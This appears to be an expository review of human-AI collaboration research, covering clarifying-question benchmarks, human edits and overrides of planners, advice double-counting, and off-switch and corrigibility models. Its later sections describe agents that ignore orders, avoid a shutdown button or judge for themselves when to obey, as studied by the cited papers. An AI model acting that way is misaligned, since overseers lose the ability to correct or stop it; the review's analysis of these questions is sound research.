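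These scores measure how much correct answers help an agent that asks for them. The simulated human in HiL-Bench has the exact answer to every planted problem and gives it immediately. A real customer might not have decided what counts as a quick pit stop, or might define it differently from their colleagues. If a person answered each question correctly 90% of the time, they would get all four right on only 66% of tasks.

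### One question at the right moment

Chen and Chen (2026), in *JarvisBench*, use a separate language model, called Jarvis, to decide when an agent needs to ask the user something. Jarvis watches the agent work so that the user doesn't have to. When a decision depends on what the user wants, Jarvis pauses the agent, asks the user a question and passes on the answer.

There are 20 tasks for single agents and 10 projects in which two or three agents work on related parts. They include planning a product launch, reviewing a contract and arranging travel. The instructions give enough information to start, but an important choice comes up only during the work. The user might need to authorise a step, for instance, or explain what a document is for. The working agent gets a score from 0 to 100 for the quality and safety of its work and for how well it follows the user's decision.

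With GPT-5.6-Sol as the intermediary, every working agent with a complete set of results improved:

| Working agent | Single-agent score, alone | With Jarvis | Questions per task | Multi-agent score, alone | With Jarvis | Questions per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 58.1 | 77.7 | 0.75 | 55.2 | 78.6 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 83.1 | 0.70 | 52.6 | 80.8 | 1.00 |
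| GPT-5.6-Sol | 57.2 | 62.1 | 0.55 | 51.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 67.1 | 0.60 | 52.9 | 65.4 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 51.6 | 76.3 | 0.85 | 53.3 | 69.4 | 0.44 |
| GLM 5.2 | 51.0 | 75.6 | 0.85 | 52.8 | 75.3 | 0.80 |

The user's input raised agents' scores by 4.9 to 24.7 points on single-agent tasks and 12.5 to 28.2 points on multi-agent projects, with at most one question per task on average. If 100 is the best possible score, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 59% of the gap between its original score and 100 on single-agent tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol closed only 11%. The agents scored similarly without the user's input, so the large differences afterwards came from how much each gained from it.

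The choice of intermediary also mattered. GPT-5.6-Sol asked 0.70 questions per task and raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on single-agent tasks by 24.1 points. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model, asked 0.85 questions per task but raised the score by only 12.3 points. The user had the same information in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the intermediary asked, when it asked, or how it passed on the answer.

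The gains would probably be smaller in everyday work. Chen and Chen selected and adapted their tasks from a pool of over 2,000, keeping those in which one short answer could make a substantial difference. They also didn't test an intermediary that paused the agent without consulting the user, so they can't rule out that the pause itself helped by prompting the agent to reconsider.

A language model played the user, as in the other tests of language-model agents. It had a fixed profile of the user's wishes and was always available to answer. A real user might take an hour to reply, and by then the agent would have either lost an hour waiting or made the choice without an answer.

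## What happens when people edit or override machine decisions

In tests of clarifying questions, simulated users know the right answer and give it only when the agent asks. Real people often intervene without being asked, by rewriting part of a plan, rejecting a recommendation or choosing a different action. They sometimes do this when the machine was right.

Suppose a share p of a planner's plans would succeed if nobody touched them. People repair a share f of the faulty plans and spoil a share b of the good ones. Their editing changes the success rate by

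(1 − p)f − pb,

which is positive only if p is below f/(f + b). If people repair half of the faulty plans and spoil a tenth of the good ones, editing helps a planner that is right less than 83% of the time. A planner that is right 95% of the time would drop to 88%. The same person can therefore improve a weak planner's results and worsen a strong one's.

### Editing a language-model agent's plan

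He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, observed both effects. They analysed the results of 248 people, recruited online, who worked with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. The researchers divided participants into four groups:

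- One group left both the plan and its execution to the agent.
- One group checked each action before the agent carried it out, and could give feedback or choose a different action.
- One group could add, delete, rewrite or split steps of the plan, but the agent then carried it out alone.
- One group could do both.

The table shows how often each group got a correct result. The researchers rated the agent's original plans from 1 to 5, where 5 means the plan covered everything the task required.

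| Task | Original plan | Agent alone | People check actions | People edit the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency exchanges | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card payment | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. Television repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Return flight | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
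| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, so the agent always missed one. To fix this, participants who could edit the plan only had to split that step, following a rule explained in a tutorial, but few got a correct result. In the alarm task, editing the already correct plan lowered accuracy from 95% to 75%, or from 89% to 82% when people also checked the actions. The changes in these two tasks were statistically significant, but the differences between the overall averages were not.

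These two tasks give rough estimates of f and b. When people only edited the plans, they repaired about 10% of the faulty currency plans and spoiled about 21% of the alarm plans that would have worked. If those rates held generally, editing would help only an agent that was right less than about a third of the time. When people also checked the actions, the rates were about 13% and 8%, which would raise the limit to roughly 62%.

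People rarely noticed faults in the plans. In the three tasks with faulty plans, 79% to 97% of participants who couldn't edit the plan said they trusted it to produce the right outcome. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Checking the actions helped most in the Japan task. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could reject its choice got a correct result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% or 6% for those who couldn't.

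All the participants had the same task description as the agent, so the study measured how well people check a plan, not how much they can improve it with knowledge the agent lacks. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, and a newer agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes. People would then have fewer plans to fix and more good plans that their edits could make worse.

Better tools could make plans easier to repair, but they don't necessarily make people better at checking them. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, an editor that displays a plan as a diagram of subtasks, each assigned to a specialised agent. Thirteen people from an industrial research lab each worked on eight questions, starting from plans that could contain errors. For four questions, they could edit the diagram by hand or ask a language model to revise the whole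 plan. For the other four, they could also ask the model to change a selected part of the plan, or to merge or split subtasks.

Participants reached the right answer 71% of the time (37 of 52) with the basic tools and 63% of the time (33 of 52) with the advanced ones, a difference small enough that it may be due to chance. The advanced tools reduced the mental effort of restructuring a plan. But as the sessions went on, participants trusted the automatic edits more and checked results less, and some accepted answers just because they looked plausible. The researchers didn't report how the plans would have done without editing, so the study can't show how much people improved them.

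A planner can also misapply a correct instruction. In a separate test, He, Kim and colleagues damaged working plans in known ways and gave a language model accurate instructions for repairing them. On plans for mathematics problems, 84% of the repaired plans gave the right answer when the model rewrote the whole plan. When it saw and rewrote only the affected part, this fell to 55%, even excluding repairs that no longer fitted the rest of the plan. The difference was largest for instructions to merge subtasks that ran side by side (76% correct for the whole plan and 2% for the part) and almost as large for instructions to add a missing step (86% and 13%). Rewriting only the affected part protected the rest of the plan, but the model often failed to restore the right connections between subtasks.

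### Choosing from the machine's best options

People can do less damage if they choose only among actions that the machine already rates highly. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 squares. At each step the fire may spread, and the player puts out one burning square. The system works as follows:

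1. An AI agent trained on the game scores every burning square, and the system rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0.
2. The system offers the player every square whose score is within a margin ε of the best, after adding a small random bonus to the others.
3. The player picks one of these squares, the fire spreads, and the process repeats.

The player can choose any burning square when ε is 1, but almost always has to follow the AI when ε is 0. Of the many values tested, around 0.1 gave the best results. At that setting, people using the system scored 29.65% better than people playing freely and 2.31% better than the AI alone.

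The score counts squares lost to fire, so for every 100 squares that people lost on their own, the AI lost about 72 and the two together lost about 70. Most of the improvement came from the AI. Still, people improved the results of an AI that played much better than they did, and they didn't have to judge when to trust it. The researchers chose the best margin after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the benefit of combining the two, although several other margins also beat the AI. They also tested only one simple game.

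The method relies on the machine's scores being roughly right. In the valley example, the planner doesn't account for fog and rates the long route 20 points below the short one. If it offered only routes within 10 points of the best, a dispatcher who knew about the fog could not choose the long route. Narrowing the options limits the harm from a person's mistakes, but it can also block the most important corrections.

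### Overriding an algorithm at work

People at work often have information that the algorithm lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied an American car-parts retailer whose algorithm recommended which slow-selling products to remove from each store. The merchants who managed the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations. In a randomised experiment, some stores followed the merchants' decisions and others followed the algorithm. The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

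The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products that were new to the market. The overall effect was negative because most products were well established or in decline, and overrides reduced profits on those.

The researchers attribute this to new parts having no sales history for the algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them directly from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore see early demand for a part before independent shops do, and merchants told the researchers that they often talk to manufacturers. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test whether those conversations made the difference.

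The way people intervene may matter as much as what they know. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) tested letting merchants at a car parts chain adjust the demand forecasts used by an algorithm, which then decided what to stock. This raised average profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the algorithm. The study's web appendix lists 24 merchants and 17,476 products, of which only 521 were in their growth stage.

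Correcting a forecast is like telling the valley planner how often fog occurs, because the algorithm can still weigh the new forecast against its other information. Overriding a stocking decision is more like telling the planner which route to take. The two experiments involved different decisions, though, so they can't show how much of the difference between a 5.77% loss and a 4.92% gain comes from the form of the intervention.

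### Giving advice the same weight every time

People with useful private information often apply it in the wrong cases. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) describe "naive advice weighting", in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time.

Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A manager knows about a promotion for the first product that isn't in the algorithm's data, and she correctly predicts 140. She has no extra information about the second and guesses 120, but the algorithm's prediction of 100 is right. If she averages the two predictions for each product, she gets 120 for the first and 110 for the second, and both are wrong. No other fixed weight would get both right, because she should rely entirely on her own prediction for the first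 product and entirely on the algorithm's for the second.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this habit increased prediction errors by 20% to 61% in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced errors by 25%. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm's prediction only to account for private information reduced errors by 34%.

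Larger datasets show the same uneven pattern. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. People's adjustments typically improved forecasts for only slightly more than half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially if the change was large.

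*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combinations showed losses on decision-making tasks and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. They tended to beat both people and AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

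That average compares the human-AI combination with either the person or the AI alone, whichever does better, so it doesn't directly measure the gain from adding a person to a planner. But when the AI does better, the comparison is with the AI alone, which corresponds to the baseline plan. The meta-analysis suggests that human involvement usually lowers the result in these cases, although the fire game and the new car parts are exceptions.

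### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer an explanation for why useful information can make decisions worse. In their model, a person makes the decision with advice from an AI. They show that

benefit of the advice = marginal value of the AI's information − penalty for using it badly.

The marginal value is what an ideal decision-maker would gain from the advice, given what the person already knows. The penalty measures how far the person's decision is from the ideal one.

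The formula is easiest to derive for estimates judged by their squared error. Let Y be the true value, m the best estimate from both sources together, and d the estimate the person actually makes. Then

E[(Y − d)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − d)²].

The equation has no third term because the error Y − m averages to zero for every combination of signals, so it is uncorrelated with m − d. The first term on the right is the error an ideal user would still make, and the second is the penalty. Subtracting both from the error the person would make without advice gives the formula above.

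Any mistake can cause the penalty, but Amin and colleagues focus on correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Suppose a person has ten measurements, plus general knowledge worth another ten equally reliable ones. The AI reports the average of five measurements, four of which the person has already seen. If the person treats the report as five new measurements, they count those four twice.

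This report contains nothing false, and one of its five measurements is new. An ideal user could use it to reduce the average squared error by 1.4%. The person who double-counts incurs a penalty equal to 7.0% of the original error, so their error ends up 5.6% higher than without the report.

In general, let S be the value of everything the person already has, measured in equally reliable measurements (20 in the example). Let a be the number of measurements behind the AI's report, and λ the share of them that the person already has. The person's average squared error is proportional to 1/S without the report and

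1/(S + a) + 2λa/(S + a)²

with it. The report reduces the error only if a is greater than S(2λ − 1). If less than half of the AI's evidence is already familiar, any report helps, even though the person double-counts some of it. If the overlap is larger, a weak AI makes the person's estimate worse.

Keeping the person's evidence as in the example gives these limits:

| Share of the AI's evidence the person already has | The report helps the person if the AI has | The AI alone is best if it has |
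|---|---|---|
| 20% | Any number of measurements | More than 31 measurements |
| 60% | More than 4 | More than 12 |
| 80% | More than 12 | More than 10 |

In the last row, the AI alone becomes the best choice before its report becomes useful to the person, so the two should never work together. Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap will stay about the same as AI improves, as long as it draws on the same sources. If people keep double-counting the shared evidence, a good enough AI will then eventually do better alone. But people who correctly allowed for that evidence would always do at least as well with the AI's report as they or the AI could do alone.

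The model could explain the car parts results. The merchants and the algorithm both have sales histories for established products, but only the merchants have information from manufacturers about new parts. But Amin and colleagues haven't measured the overlap in any workplace, and merchants may have overridden the algorithm for other reasons.

A radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), provides more direct evidence. Radiologists ignored the overlap between their own information and the AI's predictions, and gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would be best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI rather than to both.

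*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a similar problem in fact-checking. People responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's predictions for the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

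### When the planner makes the decision

In the model of Amin and colleagues, the AI advises and the person decides. The mathematics of double-counting is the same when a person advises a planner, so the planner can also count the same information twice if it treats the advice as independent of the information it already has.

Suppose the valley planner knows that fog comes on 40% of days and receives a forecast that is right 80% of the time. Meeting fog now damages the vehicle, so the short route returns −110 on a foggy day and is better only if the chance of fog is below 10%. After a forecast of clear weather, the chance of fog is 14%, so the planner should take the long route. The dispatcher has read the same forecast and says that the valley will be clear. If the planner treats this as a second, independent forecast, it lowers its estimate of the chance of fog to 4% and takes the short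 route. Her advice added no information, and acting on it reduces the expected return from 70 to 61.

The person giving the advice can help prevent this by reporting only what the planner doesn't already know. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how much to adjust an algorithm's forecast for information it lacks, rather than asking for a complete forecast. It proves that this makes predictions more accurate when people's judgements contain random error. A complete forecast also includes the person's errors in judging what the algorithm has already taken into account. In the overlap model, asking for an adjustment is also meant to bring λ close to zero, where treating the advice as independent is correct.

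Designers can also make the planner account for overlap between a person's advice and its own information. If they have records of past advice and outcomes, they can estimate how much the advice adds to that information and weight it accordingly. The planner can then apply this rule consistently, whereas a person has to judge the overlap each time and may get tired. But this works only if the records contain enough similar cases, which is unlikely for a danger that nobody has reported before.

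Another difference makes advice more valuable to a planner than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that whoever decides would use their own information perfectly without advice. A planner with a faulty model doesn't, so its gain from advice has three parts:

gain = marginal value of the advice + losses from the planner's original mistakes − losses from mistakes it makes with the advice.

In the original valley example, the whole 16-point gain from learning how often fog occurs comes from correcting the planner's original mistake.

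This may be why advice worked so much better in the drone experiment, where nearly every response improved the plan. The participants had just read about something missing from the planner's model, so they always had a reason to intervene and little risk of double-counting. The merchants had to decide for each product whether they had information the algorithm lacked.

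## How far an agent should follow a person's instruction

A planner can treat an instruction as a command and carry it out, or treat it as evidence, update its estimates and then make its own choice.

Suppose the valley planner knows that fog comes on 5% of days. The dispatcher, who is right about the weather 80% of the time, says, "Take the long route today." Obeying her returns 70. By Bayes' rule, her instruction raises the chance of fog from 5% to 17%, which is still below the 22% break-even point. A planner that treats the instruction as evidence takes the short route and averages about 74. But treating it as evidence works only if the planner knows how reliable she is. If she is really right 95% of the time, the chance of fog after her instruction is 50%, and the short route averages only 45.

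### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a very simple version of this choice. An agent is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the agent has only probabilities for it. The agent tries to get the best result for the person, as in an assistance game, and has three options:

- It can act without consulting the person, which returns U.
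- It can switch itself off, which returns 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which returns U, or switches the agent off, which returns 0.

A person who judges perfectly allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without the person, the agent can expect at most max(E[U], 0). The value of deference is the difference:

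E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the value of information again, since the person's decision reveals whether U is positive. That value is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking immediately is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

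Deference is still better in the second case, but only by half a point. If answering the question takes more than half a point's worth of Alice's time, the assistant should book the hotel without asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that an agent may stop deferring if giving feedback takes time or effort, if people make mistakes or if the game repeats.

### How much human error an agent should tolerate

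Suppose an action gains 10 points if it goes well and loses 20 if it goes badly. The person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The table compares two agents, one fairly unsure about the action and one more confident:

| | 60% chance that the action is good | 90% chance that the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | 7 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 6 − 14e | 9 − 11e |
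| Deferring is best if e is below | 3/7 (43%) | 2/11 (18%) |

In the first case, a person who makes no mistakes would allow only the good action, for an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. A person with error rate e loses an average of 6e points by stopping good actions and 8e by allowing bad ones, which leaves 6 − 14e. The agent would otherwise stop and get 0, so deferring is better as long as e is below 3/7. In the second case, the agent would otherwise act and get 7, so the person has to be much more accurate to improve on that.

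Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. If the error rate is the same for good and bad actions, their approach leads to a simple rule. Let G be the probability that the action is good times its average gain, and L the probability that it is bad times its average loss. Deferring pays if

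e < min(G, L) / (G + L).

The limit is highest, at 50%, when G and L are equal and the agent has no idea whether to act. It falls as the evidence more strongly favours either choice. If the agent learns something that lowers the chance of a good action from 60% to 10%, it should defer only to someone who errs less than about 5% of the time. A better-informed agent usually tolerates less human error because, as with edits to a plan, more of its decisions are already good and the person can spoil them. In the table, someone who errs 30% of the time adds 1.8 points for the unsure agent but subtracts 1.3 for the confident one.

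The kind of mistake the person makes matters too. The confident agent would act anyway, so deferring to her changes the result only when she vetoes the action. If she stops every bad action, deferring is worthwhile only if she also stops fewer than 22% of the good ones. If she stops only half of the bad actions, that limit falls to 11%.

People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by giving the person a probability of

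1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

of allowing the action, where a larger β means more random decisions. With β = 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring to her is then worth 3.4 for the unsure agent, which should ask her, and 6.3 for the confident one, which should not. A more extreme case in the paper is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is in no position to correct it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

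Neth points out that even a perfect judge may not be worth asking if the agent could misunderstand the answer. In the second hotel example, asking is worse than booking immediately if the assistant mistakes "yes" for "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth also argues that some agents may not value information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid a signal because it could be misleading. An agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly can also have reason to refuse free information.

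A designer could make an agent defer more by making it less sure of what people want, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the agent's value to the person. In their simulations, the return was highest when the agent was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### Learning from orders instead of obeying them

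In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue that an agent can choose better actions than the ones a person orders. In their model, the person gives a series of orders and sometimes makes mistakes. The agent uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person values, then takes the action that is best by that estimate. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many orders, so the agent can recognise an order that doesn't fit the person's goals.

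Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, the best agent of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person always gives the best order. When a person makes more mistakes, the agent takes longer to learn what they want but eventually gains more from disobeying them.

The argument fails if the agent's model is wrong. Suppose the agent doesn't know what the two routes are worth and has to learn it from the dispatcher's orders. She chooses the short route on 60% of days and the long route on 40%. Her orders could have two explanations:

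| Explanation | Return from obeying | Return from inferring that the short route is better |
|---|---|---|
| The valley is always clear, and she often chooses the long route by mistake | 82 | 90 |
| She chooses the long route whenever there is fog | 82 | 54 |

If the agent's model does not include fog, the agent will accept the first explanation and take the short route every day. This gains 8 points if the explanation is right and loses 28 if it is wrong. The agent's return falls because it treats the person's most valuable information as noise.

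Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Agents disobeyed too often when their models lacked some features that mattered to the person, and they could do worse than agents that always obeyed. Those whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than agents that always obeyed. It is therefore safer for an agent to consider too many possible reasons for an order than too few.

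Some agents used maximum likelihood, which means choosing the preferences that make the observed orders most probable. As long as the person's mistakes followed the assumed pattern, such an agent would take the same actions even if it was wrong about how often the person made mistakes. The theoretically best agent was less robust to being wrong about this.

The paper also proposes a test for features missing from the agent's model. The agent obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken alone, would be the best choice under some preferences it can represent. If some orders fail this check, the model probably lacks something, and the agent should keep obeying. In simulations, the test improved the results of agents with missing features and didn't harm the others. But it would not help in the valley, because either route could be the better one under some set of payoffs, so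 the agent could explain any single order.

Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience for now.

### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when the person and the agent each have private information. In their main example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the agent doesn't. The agent knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type, but the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

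| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code returns 0. If the agent always asks, the person should say yes on version 2.0, where the code is worth 2 on average, and no on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. The average return is 1.

The agent can do better by always running legacy code and asking only about modern code. Legacy code returns 1 on average. With modern code, the person says yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75. If the agent asked about everything, it would lose the 3 points from running legacy code on version 1.0, because the person can't distinguish that case from the one that crashes the computer.

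If the person and the agent can talk first, they can earn 2 by running the code only when it is compatible. Either the agent can report the type of code and let the person decide, or the person can report the version and let the agent decide. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision with no loss. No communication is needed if the side making the decisions already knows everything relevant that the other knows.

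Partial communication has less predictable effects: it never lowers the best achievable return, but it can make the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the agent send one more kind of message changes its best behaviour from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the person more information can have a similar effect. In a variant with three operating system versions, the agent should always ask if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the agent should run one type of code without asking, and the average return rises from 1 to 1.33.

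These results assume that the person and the agent coordinate perfectly. For instance, if the agent asks only about modern code, the person can infer the code's type from being asked. A person who overlooks such clues may make worse decisions, and Garber and colleagues show that giving that person more information can lower the return. The results also assume that there is only one decision and that getting human feedback does not reduce the return.

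### Estimating how reliable a person is

The error thresholds are useful only if the agent can estimate how often the person is wrong, which it can do by counting mistakes. If it starts by treating every error rate as equally likely and then sees k mistakes in n decisions, its estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Two mistakes in ten decisions give an estimate of 25%, which is low enough for the unsure agent in the earlier table to defer but too high for the confident one. Mistakes are harder to count when the person vetoes an action, because the agent may never find out whether it would have gone well.

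A person's average accuracy can also hide large differences between situations. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which a person steers a robot across a frozen lake. The person identifies slippery squares with 90% accuracy in clear areas but only 40% in fog, while the robot is 75% accurate everywhere. If half the squares were foggy, always trusting the person would give 65% accuracy and always trusting the robot 75%. Trusting the person in clear areas and the robot in fog would give 82.5%.

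The person chooses each move, and the robot can carry it out, block it or replace it with another. The person can then accept or oppose the robot's decision. Teams start with 80 points and gain 30 for reaching the goal. They lose 1 for each step, 10 for each fall into a hole, and 2 each time the person uses a perfect sensor to check the neighbouring squares.

In the first experiment, 30 people played a game with different robots. One robot never intervened, and the others used the same fixed rule to decide when to intervene. Scores were highest with the robot that took control and lowest with the one that never intervened. But most participants preferred a robot that blocked a move and explained why, and their least favorite was the one that took control. The explanations did not significantly improve scores.

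In the second experiment, 28 people played with an improved robot that estimated how likely each person was to accept its interventions. It updated this estimate with a counting method like the one above, simulated what might happen next, and chose when and how to intervene. Teams scored significantly higher with this robot than with the fixed rule, and 17 of the 25 people whose results the researchers analysed liked it best.

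The improvement may partly reflect better planning, because the fixed rule looked only a short way ahead. The researchers compared the new robot with a similar planner that had no model of the person, but only in simulations, where the model helped most with unskilled users. The robot also estimated people's willingness to comply rather than their accuracy, and the two can differ greatly. A version of the robot programmed to lower the score brought teams' average scores below zero.

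### Advice with stated uncertainty

People can also tell the agent how sure they are. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) tested this with a learning agent on a larger frozen lake, a 144-square grid with holes in 20% of the squares. The adviser rates squares from −2 (harmful) to +2 (beneficial), and each rating has an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. The method divides the remaining 1 − u between belief and disbelief that the square is beneficial. A rating of +2 puts all of it into belief, and −2 puts all of it into disbelief.

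The agent then combines these numbers with its own probabilities for each move, which start at 25% for each of the four directions. If the adviser rates the square on the right +2, the paper's formulas raise the probability of moving right to 57% when u is 0, 35% when u is 0.5 and 28% when u is 0.8. When u is 1, it stays at 25%. The agent keeps learning from its own experience afterwards.

The agent earned 1 point each time it reached the goal and had 10,000 attempts. Without advice, it earned 698 points on average. With advice on a tenth or a twentieth of the squares, it earned:

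| Stated uncertainty | Advice on 10% of squares | Advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Advice on about 14 squares closed 98% of the gap between the unadvised agent and a perfect score when the adviser was certain, and 58% when u was 0.4. The improvement was statistically significant for u up to 0.4 but not above that.

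However, the adviser was one of the researchers, who could see the whole map. The researchers set the uncertainty artificially, so the advice didn't become less accurate as u rose. The experiment therefore shows how much an agent loses by giving good advice too little weight, but not how well stating uncertainty protects an agent from bad advice or whether real advisers can judge their own uncertainty. Complete certainty is especially risky in this method, because rating a square −2 with u = 0 reduces the agent's probability of moving there to zero.

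### Deference as protection against mistaken confidence

So far, the agent has deferred only when its own calculations favoured doing so, which offers little protection if those calculations are wrong. In an example from Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. One agent in ten has a programming error that makes it value the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

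A faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In 5% of all cases this loses 50 points, which lowers the average return by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average return is negative whatever the person does. An off switch makes no difference if the agent can ignore it, because a faulty agent expects no benefit from stopping. If the program forces every agent to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut down any agent that disobeys, which raises the average return to 0.9.

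This case doesn't contradict the theorem of Milli and colleagues, which assumes that the agent draws correct conclusions about what the person values. Carey argues that a shutdown command should depend on as little of the program as possible, for example on one small module that engineers can check thoroughly.

Forced deference lowers the return when the agent is right. The confident agent from the earlier table expects 7 points from acting. If its confidence is justified, deferring to a person who errs 30% of the time returns only 5.7, a loss of 1.3. If the agent is badly mistaken and the action is certain to lose 100 points, deferring reduces the expected loss to 30, a gain of 70. Forced deference therefore raises the average return if such mistakes make up more than about 1.8% of cases.

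The agent can't do this calculation reliably because it doesn't recognise the cases in which it is mistaken, so its designers have to estimate how often it is mistaken. If the worst mistakes lose only a few points, forced deference may not be worthwhile, and people's overrides can do more harm than good, as they did for most products at the car parts retailer. The veto also helps only if the person notices mistakes that the agent misses.

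A forced shutdown works only if the agent can't avoid it. Carey shows that a faulty agent may take a route on which the person can't press the button. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working agent shut down and achieve nothing. The designers could try to make the agent indifferent by rewarding shutdown and continuing equally, but then a tiny benefit from avoiding the button could be enough to make the agent avoid it.

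Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes ranking the agent's goals so that no amount of success at its task can outweigh deference. Keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth and avoiding large side effects also rank above the task. Nayebi proves that this ranking ensures deference in the off-switch game with private information. Unlike the original result, the proof doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

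In the file-deletion example, an agent that always defers without sharing its information earns 1, which is 0.75 less than the best it and the person could achieve without talking. If it also reports the type of code, the person can make the right decision every time, and the return rises to 2. Forced deference therefore reduces the return less when the agent can tell the person what it knows. But the person must be able to understand the report and have time to act on it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers the related problem of when to use human oversight if there isn't enough of it to check every action.
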